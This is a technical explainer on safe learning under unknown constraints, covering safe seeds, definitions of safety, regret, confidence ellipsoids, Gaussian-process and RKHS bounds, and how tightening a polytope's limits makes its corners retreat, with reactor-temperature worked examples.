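# Safe reinforcement learning with shrinking safe sets: optimising under uncertain objectives and constraints

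## Optimising when the limits must be learned

Safe optimisation, or safe learning, is the task of improving a system by trial and error when no trial may break a safety limit. In an ordinary constrained problem, an engineer can write down the limits beforehand and search within them. In safe optimisation, the engineer can learn how good a choice is, and how close it comes to a limit, only by trying it and taking a noisy measurement. Going past a limit would reveal it most clearly, but this is not allowed. The problem arises in robot tuning, chemical processing and the choice of medical treatments.

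Take a chemical reactor whose controller has one adjustable setting, x. Raising x shortens each batch but also drives up the peak temperature, and the vessel is in danger above 90 °C. The engineer knows the figure of 90 °C but not the setting at which this particular reactor reaches it. Reactor temperature is also the example that Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, give of a limit that has to hold in every trial. Write f(x) for the length of a batch and g(x) for the peak temperature minus 90. A real plant will have limits on pressure and flow as well, so the general problem has m of them:

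minimise f(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

The true safe set contains the settings that meet all the real limits. The learner, the person or program that picks the trials, does not know this set. Each trial returns f(x) and every g_i(x), each with some error. The source of the readings on the limits is called the feasibility oracle. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) states the problem in this form. Other papers maximise a performance score or write safety as g_i(x) ≥ 0, which changes only the signs.

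Much of the work on optimisation under unknown constraints does not require every tested setting to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) cites an earlier method that also learns an unknown constraint but may test settings that violate it. Such a method is acceptable in a simulation but not on a real reactor.

### What the learner needs at the start

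If the learner knows only that limits exist, no rule for picking the first trial can guarantee safety. The learner has no data yet, and for every setting there is some possible reactor, consistent with everything it knows, that overheats at exactly that setting. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) calls the problem without assumptions a "hopeless task". It therefore assumes a safe seed, as does nearly all later work. The seed is a choice, or a small set of choices, that the learner knows to be safe before learning starts. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) explains that this is a strong assumption, because the seed has to be safe under every constraint function that the learner considers possible.

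In practice the seed tends to be whatever people already do. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on telecommunications networks, takes it from current deployment settings. Berkenkamp and his co-authors expect to get one from a simulator or expert knowledge, and expect it to perform poorly. Sometimes the structure of the problem supplies a seed. In *Safety by Design* (2026), the size of an action scales both its average cost and the fluctuations around that average, so an action of size zero is always safe.

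With only a seed, the learner can only repeat it. To move away, it must infer something about settings nobody has tried, which requires the limits to have some regularity. The simplest kind is a cap on how fast a function can change, called its Lipschitz constant. Suppose the seed setting is x = 5, the peak temperature there is 84 °C, and the peak can change by at most 2 °C per unit of x. The seed is 6 °C below the limit, so every setting within 3 units of it must be safe. If the learner can measure the temperature at the seed only to within 1 °C, it can count on a margin of 5 °C and move up to 2.5 units. After measuring at the new setting, it can take another step.

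The distance from the limit in this example is the setting's slack, which is how far a setting is from breaking a given constraint, in the units of that constraint. A learner needs slack to explore. If it can measure only to within 1 °C, it cannot explore beyond a setting with less than 1 °C of slack, however many trials it runs, so it may never find the best safe setting. In their guarantee, Sui and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the best setting that a learner of given accuracy could reach from the seed, rather than with the best setting overall. The worst case is a true safe set in two pieces separated by unsafe settings, with the optimum in the piece without the seed. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring more seed points. With linear limits, the number of seed points need only grow in proportion to the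 number of adjustable variables, which seems a moderate requirement if there are few variables.

Papers differ in the regularity they assume. Some assume that the limits are linear, some that their slopes change slowly, and some model each unknown function as a Gaussian process, which gives every untried point a predicted value and an uncertainty. All of them need some regularity, because otherwise data about neighbouring settings would not help to predict whether an untried setting is safe.

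The last ingredient concerns the noise. Most of the theory assumes that the measurement error η is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that

E[exp(λη)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real number λ.

This condition requires the error to average zero and have a variance of at most σ². It also makes large errors rare: the chance of an error larger than u in either direction is at most 2·exp(−u²/2σ²). With σ = 1 °C, a reading is wrong by more than 5 °C less than once in 100,000 measurements. If only the variance were known, Chebyshev's inequality would give a limit of once in 25. Errors that average zero satisfy the condition if they are normally distributed or stay within a fixed range. A thermocouple that occasionally drops out and reports room temperature may not satisfy it, at least with a useful σ, and its errors are in the dangerous direction.

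### Three demands that all go by the name of safety

The strictest of the demands in common use covers the whole run of T trials at once:

P( g_i(x_t) ≤ 0 for every limit i and every trial t ≤ T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is a small failure probability that the user picks. Because "every" is inside the bracket, the guarantee covers the whole run, which is stricter than covering each trial separately. If each of 100 trials were independently safe with probability 95%, the chance of a run without any violation would be about 0.6%. Usmanova and colleagues get the guarantee for the run by splitting δ evenly, so that each trial may fail with probability δ/T. For δ = 5% and 100 trials, that is 0.05% per trial.

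Even this requirement can allow unsafe batches, because g usually stands for the true or average value at a setting, without noise. This doesn't matter if the noise is only sensor error, but batches themselves can differ. If the peak temperature at some setting is normally distributed with a mean of 89 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, that setting satisfies g(x) ≤ 0, yet almost a third of its batches exceed 90 °C. *Safety by Design* avoids this problem by requiring that the cost that actually occurs, not just its mean, stay below the threshold with high probability.

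A weaker requirement is safety in expectation, which means that the average of the constraint over all the randomness in a trial must be at most zero. A setting that gives a peak of 80 °C in 99 batches out of 100 and a runaway reaction at 500 °C in the other one has a mean peak of 84.2 °C, so it passes. This weaker requirement allows more exploration. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that methods with a safe fallback generally assume a cap on how bad a violation can get and a known amount of slack in the fallback, which together let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability. For example, if the fallback has 1 unit of slack and no violation exceeds 9 units, the learner can try anything in one round out of ten and still be safe on average, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, although it may exceed the limit by 9 units in that round.

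A constraint on the total over time gives even weaker protection to a single trial. In work on long-term constraints, the sum of g(x_t) over T rounds must grow more slowly than T, so that the average violation tends to zero. Suppose that 99 batches peak at 88 °C, 2 °C below the limit, and one batch peaks at 288 °C. The 99 safe batches contribute −198 to the sum and the disastrous one contributes +198, so the total violation is zero.

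Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, avoid this cancellation by replacing g with its positive part, so that a safe round counts as zero and cannot offset a violation. They then square it so that large violations weigh more heavily. In the example, the sum becomes 198² = 39,204 instead of zero. This is clearly better, but a bound on the sum still only loosely limits the largest violation. Their bound on the sum of squares grows like √T. With a constant of one, it would allow a total of 100 over 10,000 rounds, which a single violation of 10 units would reach. They also prove a bound for each round, which falls like 1/T^(1/6) and holds if the limits are differentiable, the run is long enough and the start is nearly safe. With a constant of one, that bound takes a million rounds to fall to a tenth of a unit.

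Long-run totals are the right measure for some constraints, such as an advertising budget, because an advertiser who overspends on Monday can save on Tuesday. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) accordingly limits the older kind of result, which lets slack cancel violations, to constraints that are cumulative by nature. But average safety is the wrong measure for the Mars rover in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023), where one violation may end the mission. Sridharan and Yoo find that many of the difficulties of their problem disappear once constraint values need only be small on average, so when a theorem looks surprisingly strong, it is worth checking whether it guarantees safety at every step or only on average.

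### Regret

Some users want only a good setting at the end, and for them the natural measure of success is how far the final choice falls short of the best safe one. Others run the system for profit while they learn. Their measure is regret, the total loss over all decisions compared with always making the best safe decision:

Regret_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min Σ f_t(x), with both sums over t = 1, …, T and the minimum over safe x.

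The subscript on f means the objective can change from round to round. If the best safe setting takes 50 minutes a batch and the learner's first three batches take 60, 55 and 52, the regret after three rounds is 17 minutes. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than T, since the average regret per round then goes to zero.

Low regret and safety conflict, because the trials that teach the learner most about a limit are often near it. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both keep regret growing more slowly than T and stay safe with high probability. This holds even in a multi-armed bandit, where the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with random payoffs. Both become possible if the learner has a safe seed with slack and knows how much of each limit the seed uses. The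 paper considers these assumptions realistic, since many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

### Reinforcement learning as the same problem

Reinforcement learning applies trial and error to sequences of decisions. At each step the system is in some state, the learner takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state. Safe versions add a cost that records harm or risk. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. In the reactor, the state might be the current temperature and how fast it is rising, the action a valve position, and the reward the amount of product.

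A policy usually has adjustable parameters, and these can serve as x. Stenger and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole. The controller has four gains, and they tune one of them between −10 and −2. For each candidate value, they run the cart for 30 seconds through a series of jumps in its target position and compute a single score from the recorded motion. They omit the equations of motion because the method never uses them. A safety limit can come from the same recording. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle over the whole path. A problem with thousands of separate decisions thus becomes one choice of parameters per episode, and each episode ends with a noisy measurement of f and each g_i.

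For policies that behave randomly or meet random conditions, f and g_i become averages over episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this form to train a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they distinguish two kinds of limit. One keeps the expected total cost of an episode under a budget. The other requires the system to stay in safe states for the entire episode with at least a stated probability. A suitable choice of cost can ensure that any policy meeting the first limit also meets the second, but the two are not equivalent. The probability in the second limit is also different from the δ of the previous pages, which is the chance that the learner ends up with a policy that breaks the limit. If the limit allows 1% of episodes to end in a collision, a policy can satisfy it and still crash once in a hundred flights.

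The safe seed is now a safe policy, and what the learner can aim for depends on how much it knows about that policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) treats two cases. If the learner has a strictly safe policy and knows its cost, it can aim for zero constraint violation with high probability. If it knows only that such a policy exists and how much slack that policy has, it can aim only to keep the total violation bounded.

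### Three meanings of shrinking

In safe learning, "shrinking" refers to several operations on sets, all unrelated to the shrinkage estimators of statistics, which pull noisy estimates towards zero or a common mean.

The first meaning is tightening each limit by a fixed amount, so that g_i(x) ≤ 0 becomes g_i(x) ≤ −τ. In the resulting shrunk set, the reactor must stay below, say, 88 °C instead of 90 °C. Usmanova and her co-authors justify this on practical grounds, because their algorithm measures at points a short distance from its current choice, and some of these could lie just outside the true safe set. If the points are up to half a unit of x away and the temperature can rise by 2 °C per unit, tightening the limit by 1 °C keeps them all inside. *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of tightening, which it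 calls geometric shrinkage, as a central tool for proving that an algorithm stays safe with few measurements.

In other papers, the margin shrinks. This is the distance a method keeps from a limit because the limit's location is uncertain. The learner works inside a certified safe set, which contains the choices that satisfy the constraints under every model still consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level. As more data rule out more models, the margin narrows and the certified safe set grows, so "shrinking uncertainty" in these papers implies a larger set of permitted choices. In the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, the certified safe set never shrinks.

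Finally, the true safe set may shrink because the world changes. For example, as a cooling pump wears, a setting that peaked at 84 °C last year may peak at 91 °C now. Stenger and colleagues list actuator wear among the reasons why tuning sometimes has to adapt over time, and they note that old data then become outdated. A learner whose certified safe set can only grow will keep certifying that setting based on measurements that were correct when it took them.

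## From noisy measurements to a set certified safe

Suppose for now that the true safe set stays fixed and that every limit is linear. Limit i then has the form a_i·x ≤ b_i, where x lists the d adjustable settings and a_i·x is a weighted sum of them. Together, the m limits are Ax ≤ b, so the true safe set is a polytope, a region with flat sides. The learner knows that the sides are flat but not where they lie. Each limit has only d + 1 unknown numbers, the weights in a_i and the threshold b_i, and once the learner has estimated them, it can predict the constraint at untried settings.

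### Measuring around a safe point

Usmanova and colleagues start from a point known to be safe and measure at 2d points around it, one small step up and one small step down in each of the d settings, taking several readings at each point. Fereydounian and colleagues use the same scheme. The steps are necessary because any number of readings at a single point would give only the constraint's value there, not how it changes as the settings change.

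A reading on limit i at the point x equals a_i·x − b_i plus an error. Least squares picks the a_i and b_i that make the sum of squared differences between readings and predictions as small as possible. Let X be the matrix with one row per reading, each row holding the measured point followed by −1 (the −1 multiplies b_i), and let y be the list of readings. The estimate is

(â_i, b̂_i) = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

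and if the learner fixed the points in advance, its errors have the covariance matrix Σ = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where σ is the noise level. This matrix depends on where the learner measured and not on what the readings were, so an engineer can work out how precise a plan of measurements will be before carrying it out.

The confidence ellipsoid contains every pair z = (a, b) that is close enough to the estimate ẑ = (â_i, b̂_i):

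(z − ẑ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − ẑ) ≤ β².

If the confidence multiplier β is large enough, the ellipsoid contains the true limit with the stated probability. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where the data provide less information. Each point in it is one possible version of limit i, and picking one version of every limit gives one possible polytope. The certified safe set is the intersection of all these polytopes.

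There are infinitely many polytopes to check, but the worst one for a given x has a simple formula. Write v = (x, −1), so that a·x − b = z·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of z·v over the ellipsoid is ẑ·v + β√(vᵀΣv). The square root is the prediction error at x, written s(x) from here on. It is the typical error of the fitted constraint value at that point. The certified safe set therefore contains exactly the x for which, for every limit i,

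b̂_i − â_i·x ≥ β·s(x).

The left side is the estimated slack and the right side is the margin. If the ellipsoid contains the true limit, the true slack at x differs from the estimated slack by at most β·s(x), so the true slack cannot be negative.

Usmanova and colleagues also rewrite the prediction error in a form that explains how the margin behaves:

s(x) = σ√( 1/N + (x − x̄)ᵀR(x − x̄) ),

where N is the number of readings, x̄ is the average of the measured points, and R is large when those points lie close together. The term 1/N comes from the uncertain height of the fit at x̄. The other term comes from its uncertain slope. A small error in the slope does no harm at x̄ itself, but its effect on the prediction grows in proportion to the distance from x̄. The margin therefore widens away from the data, and the certified safe set has curved sides even though the true one has flat sides.

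### A worked example

Take one setting with the true limit x ≤ 1, noise σ = 0.1 and multiplier β = 3. The learner takes half its readings at −0.2 and half at 0.2. Then x̄ = 0 and R = 1/(0.04N), because every reading lies 0.2 from the centre. If the fitted line happens to equal the truth, the estimated slack is 1 − x and the margin is

0.3·√( 1/N + x²/(0.04N) ).

With 100 readings, the margin is 0.03 at x = 0, about 0.04 at x = 0.2 and 0.133 at x = 0.867. The last margin equals the slack at that point, so the learner can certify no points beyond it. With 400 readings, the certified limit moves to x = 0.929, where the margin is 0.071, roughly half the margin at the previous limit. At this rate, certifying x = 0.99 would take about 23,000 readings.

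It often pays more to change where the readings are than to add to them, as the same calculation gives for some other plans:

| Readings | Certified limit |
|---|---|
| 100 at −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.867 |
| 400 at −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.929 |
| 100 at −0.4 and 0.4 | 0.924 |
| 100 at −0.2 and 0.2, then 100 at 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.956 |

Doubling the distance between the points helps almost as much as quadrupling the data. The last plan uses 200 readings and does even better. Both of its new points were inside the certified safe set when the learner moved to them.

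Usmanova and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation that compared their algorithm, which measures along its path, with a method that takes the same number of measurements in the initially known safe region before optimising. Measuring along the path gave a larger certified safe set and a better final result. They also tried a variant in which the learner keeps measuring until the next point passes the slack condition. This variant needed far fewer measurements than their theorem prescribes, because the theorem covers the worst case.

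In practice, the fitted slope will differ from the true one. With 100 readings at ±0.2, the slope has a standard error of 0.05. If the fitted slope is 0.9 instead of 1, the fitted line puts the limit at 1.11, dangerously above the true limit of 1, but the certified limit is 0.949. If the fitted slope is 1.1, the certified limit is only 0.797. The margin here keeps the learner safe when the fit underestimates the slope, but when the fit overestimates it, the learner gives up more of the true safe set than necessary.

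### Dividing the failure probability

The guarantee depends on every ellipsoid containing the true limit it estimates. With m limits and T rounds, there are mT ellipsoids, and any of them could miss. Usmanova and colleagues divide the total failure probability, δ, evenly among them, so each may fail with probability at most δ/(mT). The probability that at least one fails is then at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ.

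This argument, the union bound, holds even if the failures aren't independent. Here they are far from independent, because the ellipsoid in round 51 uses nearly all the same readings as the one in round 50. If the earlier ellipsoid is right, the later one probably is too, but the sum counts both risks in full. The division is therefore wasteful, though less so than one might expect.

If the noise is normally distributed and the learner fixes all its measuring points in advance, the squared distance in the ellipsoid formula follows a chi-squared distribution with d + 1 degrees of freedom. With one setting (d = 1), the ellipsoid misses the truth with probability exp(−β²/2), so the multiplier of 3 in the example gives a failure probability of about 1.1%. For a single limit in a single round, δ = 5% requires β = 2.45. With three limits and 100 rounds, the 5% is split equally among 300 ellipsoids,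 and β rises only to 4.17.

The condition that the learner fixed its points in advance is harder to meet. In the last row of the table, the learner went to 0.8 only because its first 100 readings certified that point. Its choice of points now depends on earlier errors, and the chi-squared calculation no longer applies. For this case Usmanova and colleagues take a multiplier from a 2008 paper by Dani, Hayes and Kakade:

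β = max{ √(128·d·ln N·ln(N²/δ)), (8/3)·ln(N²/δ) },

with each ellipsoid's share of the failure probability in place of δ. For one setting, 100 readings and a share of 1%, this gives β ≈ 90. In the example the certified limit would fall from 0.867 to about 0.06, so the certificate would not even cover the point 0.2, where the learner has already measured.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, found a much smaller multiplier that also allows each choice to depend on everything before it. They add a small penalty λ on large coefficients to the least-squares fit, which turns XᵀX into V = XᵀX + λI, and they assume a known upper limit S on the length of the vector (a, b). In the notation used here, their multiplier is

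β = √( 2·ln( √(det V / det λI) / δ ) ) + √λ·S/σ.

The first term accounts for the noise and the second for the bias from the penalty. The determinant of V measures how much information the readings contain. With λ = 0.01, S = 1.5 and δ = 1%, the example's 100 readings give β ≈ 6.4 and a certified limit of about 0.75.

This multiplier covers all rounds at once, so δ does not have to be divided by T. The proof uses the errors so far to construct a running score that starts at 1, has an expected value that never rises, and exceeds 1/δ in any round in which the ellipsoid misses the true limit. A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. This bound still holds if the score is read at a round that depends on the data, and the proof uses the first round, if any, in which the ellipsoid misses. The probability that the ellipsoid ever misses is therefore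 at most δ.

δ now has to be divided only among the m limits. According to Abbasi-Yadkori and his co-authors, the 2008 bound also holds for all sufficiently late rounds together. If so, Usmanova and colleagues did not need to divide δ by T either, although doing so increases their multiplier only slightly because δ appears inside a logarithm. Because the newer multiplier covers every round, it grows slowly as readings accumulate, roughly like √(d·ln N). The prediction error falls like 1/√N if the readings stay well spread, so the margin still shrinks.

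### Curved limits

A straight line fitted near the safe seed predicts a curved limit poorly. A Gaussian process can replace it. Stenger and colleagues report that most work on tuning controllers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model of the objective to choose each trial, uses a Gaussian process as that model. The user chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the points and l is a length-scale. Under this kernel, values at points much closer together than l are nearly equal, and values at points several length-scales apart are nearly uncorrelated.

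From N readings y, the model computes a mean and a standard deviation at every point:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

s(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured points, K holds the kernel values between the measured points themselves, and λ stands for the variance of the noise. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation, which most papers write as σ(x), plays the part of the prediction error in the linear case, and the confidence bounds are μ(x) ± β·s(x). For a constraint of the form g(x) ≤ 0, the certified safe set contains the points where

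μ(x) + β·s(x) ≤ 0.

This example uses a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single reading of −2 at the safe seed x = 0. At x = 0.5 the mean is −1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48. With β = 3 the upper bound is −0.31, which is below the limit of 0, so the point is certified safe. At x = 1 the mean is −1.20 and the standard deviation is 0.80, so the upper bound is 1.19, above the limit. The certified safe set ends just short of x = 0.6. Far from the data, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

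Before the first reading, this rule certifies no points, not even the seed. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the seed to the certified safe set by definition. This method and others differ in how they choose the next certified point to measure, and the SafeOpt rule is the best known. The certificate does not depend on that choice, because β has to be valid for all points and all rounds together.

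### Two ways to justify the bound

The model computes μ and s whether or not a Gaussian process describes the real constraint, so a guarantee based on them requires an assumption about the constraint. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) calls the two common choices the Bayesian and the frequentist approach.

The Bayesian assumption is that nature drew the function at random from the very Gaussian process that the user chose. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, derive a multiplier from it for a finite set D of candidate points. At a fixed point in a fixed round, the true value is normally distributed around μ(x) with standard deviation s(x), so it lies more than β standard deviations away with probability at most exp(−β²/2). A union bound over the points and the rounds then gives

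β = √( 2·ln( |D|·π²t²/(6δ) ) )

in round t, where |D| is the number of candidates. (The paper writes β for the square of this.) The factor π²t²/6 divides δ over an unlimited number of rounds. Round 1 gets about 61% of the failure probability and round 100 gets 0.006%, and all the shares add up to one. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, the multiplier in round 100 is 6.26. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* has to cover an objective and a constraint together, so it puts an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which raises the multiplier to 6.37.

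The Bayesian assumption is awkward for a safety engineer because a given reactor has one temperature curve, while the 5% refers to an imaginary population of reactors whose curves follow the chosen process. The frequentist approach treats the curve as fixed and unknown, and only the noise as random. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) describes the Gaussian process in this setting as "only a surrogate". The process supplies the formulas for μ and s, but the noise need not be Gaussian. The user must instead state a limit on how complicated the curve can be.

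### The RKHS norm

That limit applies to the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that can be built from the kernel. Each function is either a weighted sum of bumps k(x_j, ·) at several points x_j, with positive or negative weights α_j, or a limit of such sums. The squared norm of a weighted sum is the sum of α_i·α_j·k(x_i, x_j) over all i and j. A single squared exponential bump of height 2 has norm 2.

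The norm is a price for both height and steepness. If k(x, x) = 1, the function can never exceed its norm in size. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, give the inequality behind the steepness part, which for such a kernel becomes

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·√( 2 − 2k(x, x′) ).

With the squared exponential kernel, a function needs a norm of at least 2.06 to rise by 1 over half a length-scale, and at least 10 to rise by 1 over a tenth of a length-scale. Assuming that the norm is at most B therefore rules out a constraint that is safely below the limit at the measured points but jumps above it just beside them. For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the space contains only linear functions and the norm is the length of the weight vector, so B bounds this length, as S did in the linear bound.

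The Bayesian and frequentist assumptions are incompatible for the usual kernels. Srinivas and colleagues note that a random draw from a Gaussian process almost surely has an infinite norm in the RKHS of the same kernel, because such draws are rougher than the functions in that space. Neither guarantee implies the other, so it isn't valid to justify the model by the Bayesian assumption and then take β from a frequentist theorem.

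### How large the multiplier has to be

For a function with norm at most B, the multiplier must cover two sources of error. Before any data arrive, μ = 0 and s = 1 while the function can be as large as B, so β has to be at least B. The rest of the multiplier covers the noise. It depends on the maximum information gain γ, the most that a given number of readings could reveal about the function:

γ = max ½·ln det(I + K/λ), with the maximum over all sets of that many points.

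The same kind of determinant appears in the linear multiplier. Srinivas and colleagues show that, for T readings, γ grows like d·ln T for linear functions and at most like (ln T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, their bound grows like a power of T. With one setting (d = 1) and ν = 2.5, which gives fairly smooth functions, the power is 2/7.

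Their own frequentist multiplier, for noise that never exceeds a known size, is

β = √( 2B² + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ) ).

Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced it with

β = B + σ·√( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

where γ refers to the readings before round t. This holds for any sub-Gaussian noise with parameter σ. With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 5%, the older formula gives about 1,150 and the newer one 7.3. An engineer who used the older one would hardly ever certify a new point. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which proves a similar extension of the linear result, calls the older bound "quite loose", and that seems polite.

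Chowdhury and Gopalan get the improvement by adapting the running-score argument of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The original proof averages the score over a random direction in the space of coefficients, and its bound grows with the dimension of that space. That dimension is infinite for most kernels, so Chowdhury and Gopalan instead average over random functions and random sequences of numbers at the same time. For a linear kernel, their result reduces to the earlier one.

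Later changes to this formula have been small by comparison. *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025), which applies these bounds to phase I cancer trials, uses a version by Bogunovic and co-authors that omits the added 1. With λ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, this lowers β from 7.3 to 7.1. A learner can also replace the maximum γ with the determinant for the points it has measured, as the linear formula does. This helps most when the readings are close together and carry little information.

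The form μ ± β·s is itself a larger source of inefficiency. Far from all data, μ is close to 0, and with B = 2 the function cannot be larger than 2, so the error there is at most about 2. The bound allows an error of 7.3 because β multiplies all of s(x), including the part unrelated to noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) identifies this fault in a kernel bound that Abbasi-Yadkori published in 2013. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and the weights are nearly zero far from the data, so noise in the readings hardly affects the mean there. The paper accounts for noise with separate terms that depend on the kernel and the data, which makes its bounds less inflated in unexplored regions. This matters for safe learning because the learner wants to add unexplored points just beyond the certified safe set.

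Other recent work drops the probability model of the noise. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, assume only that the noise stays within known bounds. Their result is deterministic, so it has no δ, and it covers functions with several outputs, such as the unknown forces on a drone. They keep the form of a centre plus or minus a width so that existing optimisation software can use it. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) instead caps the total energy of the noise, which in the simplest case is the sum of the squared errors. With enough data, probabilistic bounds become narrower than this paper's bounds, because independent errors with mean zero cancel out. If the errors are not independent with mean zero, the shrinking probabilistic intervals "may be misleading", according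 to the paper.

All these frequentist bounds take B as given. Srinivas and colleagues remark that a user who doesn't know B can start with a guess and double it when necessary. That works when regret is the only penalty, because the learner just loses some reward before correcting a wrong guess. In safe learning, a guess that is too low makes the certified safe set too large from the first round, and the learner may find out only by breaking a limit.

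## Shrinking a safe set: geometry and cost

With linear limits, the margin β·s(x) varies from point to point. This gives the certified safe set curved sides and makes it hard to work out how much the learner loses by staying inside it. A constant margin is easier to analyse. Let D be the true safe set {x : Ax ≤ b}. Fereydounian and colleagues tighten every limit by the same amount τ and call the operation geometric shrinkage. The shrunk set is

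D_τ = {x : Ax − b + τ1 ≤ 0},

where 1 is a column of ones. A point belongs to D_τ if it has a slack of at least τ in every limit. The sides of D_τ are parallel to those of D, and side i moves inwards by τ/‖a_i‖, where ‖a_i‖ is the length of the row a_i.

The result depends on how the engineer writes the limits. The inequalities x ≤ 1 and 10x ≤ 10 describe the same limit, but subtracting τ = 0.1 from the right-hand side moves the first limit to 0.9 and the second only to 0.99. A single τ also takes the same number off a temperature in °C and a pressure in bar, so it makes sense to rescale the limits first. In the examples below, all rows have length one, so each side moves by exactly τ.

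### How far the corners retreat

When each side of a safe set moves inward by τ, the corners move further than the sides. If the set is the unit square, with both settings between 0 and 1, and τ = 0.1, the corner at (1, 1) moves to (0.9, 0.9), a distance of 0.141. Sharper corners move further. In a triangle with a 20-degree tip between two sides of length 1, a point on the centre line at distance r from the tip is r·sin 10° from each long side, so the new tip lies τ/sin 10° ≈ 5.8τ from the old one. With τ = 0.1 that is 0.58, more than half the length of the triangle.

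Fereydounian and colleagues bound this effect for any bounded polytope. If D_τ is not empty, no point of D is farther than α_D·τ from it, where

α_D = √d/ρ_min(D).

ρ_min(D) measures how sharp the corners are. If d limits have linearly independent rows a_i, their boundaries meet in a single point. The smallest singular value of the matrix of these rows is the shortest possible length of Σλ_i·a_i when the squares of the weights λ_i add up to one. ρ_min(D) is the lowest such singular value over all sets of d limits with linearly independent rows, including those whose boundaries meet outside D.

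Each row is an arrow pointing straight out of its side. At a corner of the square, the two arrows are at right angles, and every such combination has length 1. At the 20-degree tip, they point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel, so the shortest combination has length 0.246. The bound is therefore √2·τ = 1.41τ for the square and √2·τ/0.246 = 5.76τ for the triangle. Both values are exact. The boundary lines of these two shapes meet only at the corners, because opposite sides of the square are parallel.

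The proof takes a few lines. Let x be a point of D outside D_τ and let p be the point of D_τ nearest to it. Because p is the nearest point, x − p is a combination Σλ_i·a_i, with no negative weights, of rows whose tightened limits hold with equality at p, and at most d independent rows suffice. For each of them a_i·p = b_i − τ and a_i·x ≤ b_i, so a_i·(x − p) ≤ τ. Hence

‖x − p‖² = Σλ_i·a_i·(x − p) ≤ τ·Σλ_i ≤ τ·√d·‖λ‖ ≤ τ·√d·‖x − p‖/ρ_min(D).

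The third step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last follows from the definition of ρ_min(D). (If the combination has fewer than d rows, adding independent ones can only lower the smallest singular value.) Dividing by ‖x − p‖ gives the bound.

### Why meeting points outside the set matter

In their printed proof, Fereydounian and colleagues instead compare each corner of D with the point where the same d limits meet after tightening, and they assume that this point lies in D_τ. This assumption fails when tightening removes a short side. Suppose a cut straight across the triangle removes the last 0.1 of the tip. With τ = 0.1, the cut side moves to 0.2 from the old tip, but the two long sides now meet 0.58 from it, so the cut side vanishes. Its two original corners are about 0.48 from D_τ.

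The angles of the cut triangle are all 80 or 100 degrees, so it has no sharp corners. A constant calculated from those corners alone would give a bound of 0.16, which is wrong by a factor of three. The lemma still holds because ρ_min(D) also includes the missing tip, where the long sides would meet if extended, and this gives a bound of 0.58. Usmanova and colleagues had defined ρ_min from the corners of D only, which would not be enough here.

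Counting outside points can also make the bound very loose. If one side of the unit square tilts by one degree, its line meets the line of the opposite side about 57 units away, at an angle of 1 degree, and α_D rises from 1.41 to 115. With τ = 0.1, the bound is then 11.5, although the shape's diagonal is about 1.4 and its corners retreat by at most 0.143. The bound is also loose for blunt corners. A 160-degree corner retreats by only 1.02τ, but its bound is 5.76τ, the same as for a 20-degree tip. This happens because the smallest singular value is low whenever two rows are nearly parallel, whether they point in the same direction or in opposite ones.

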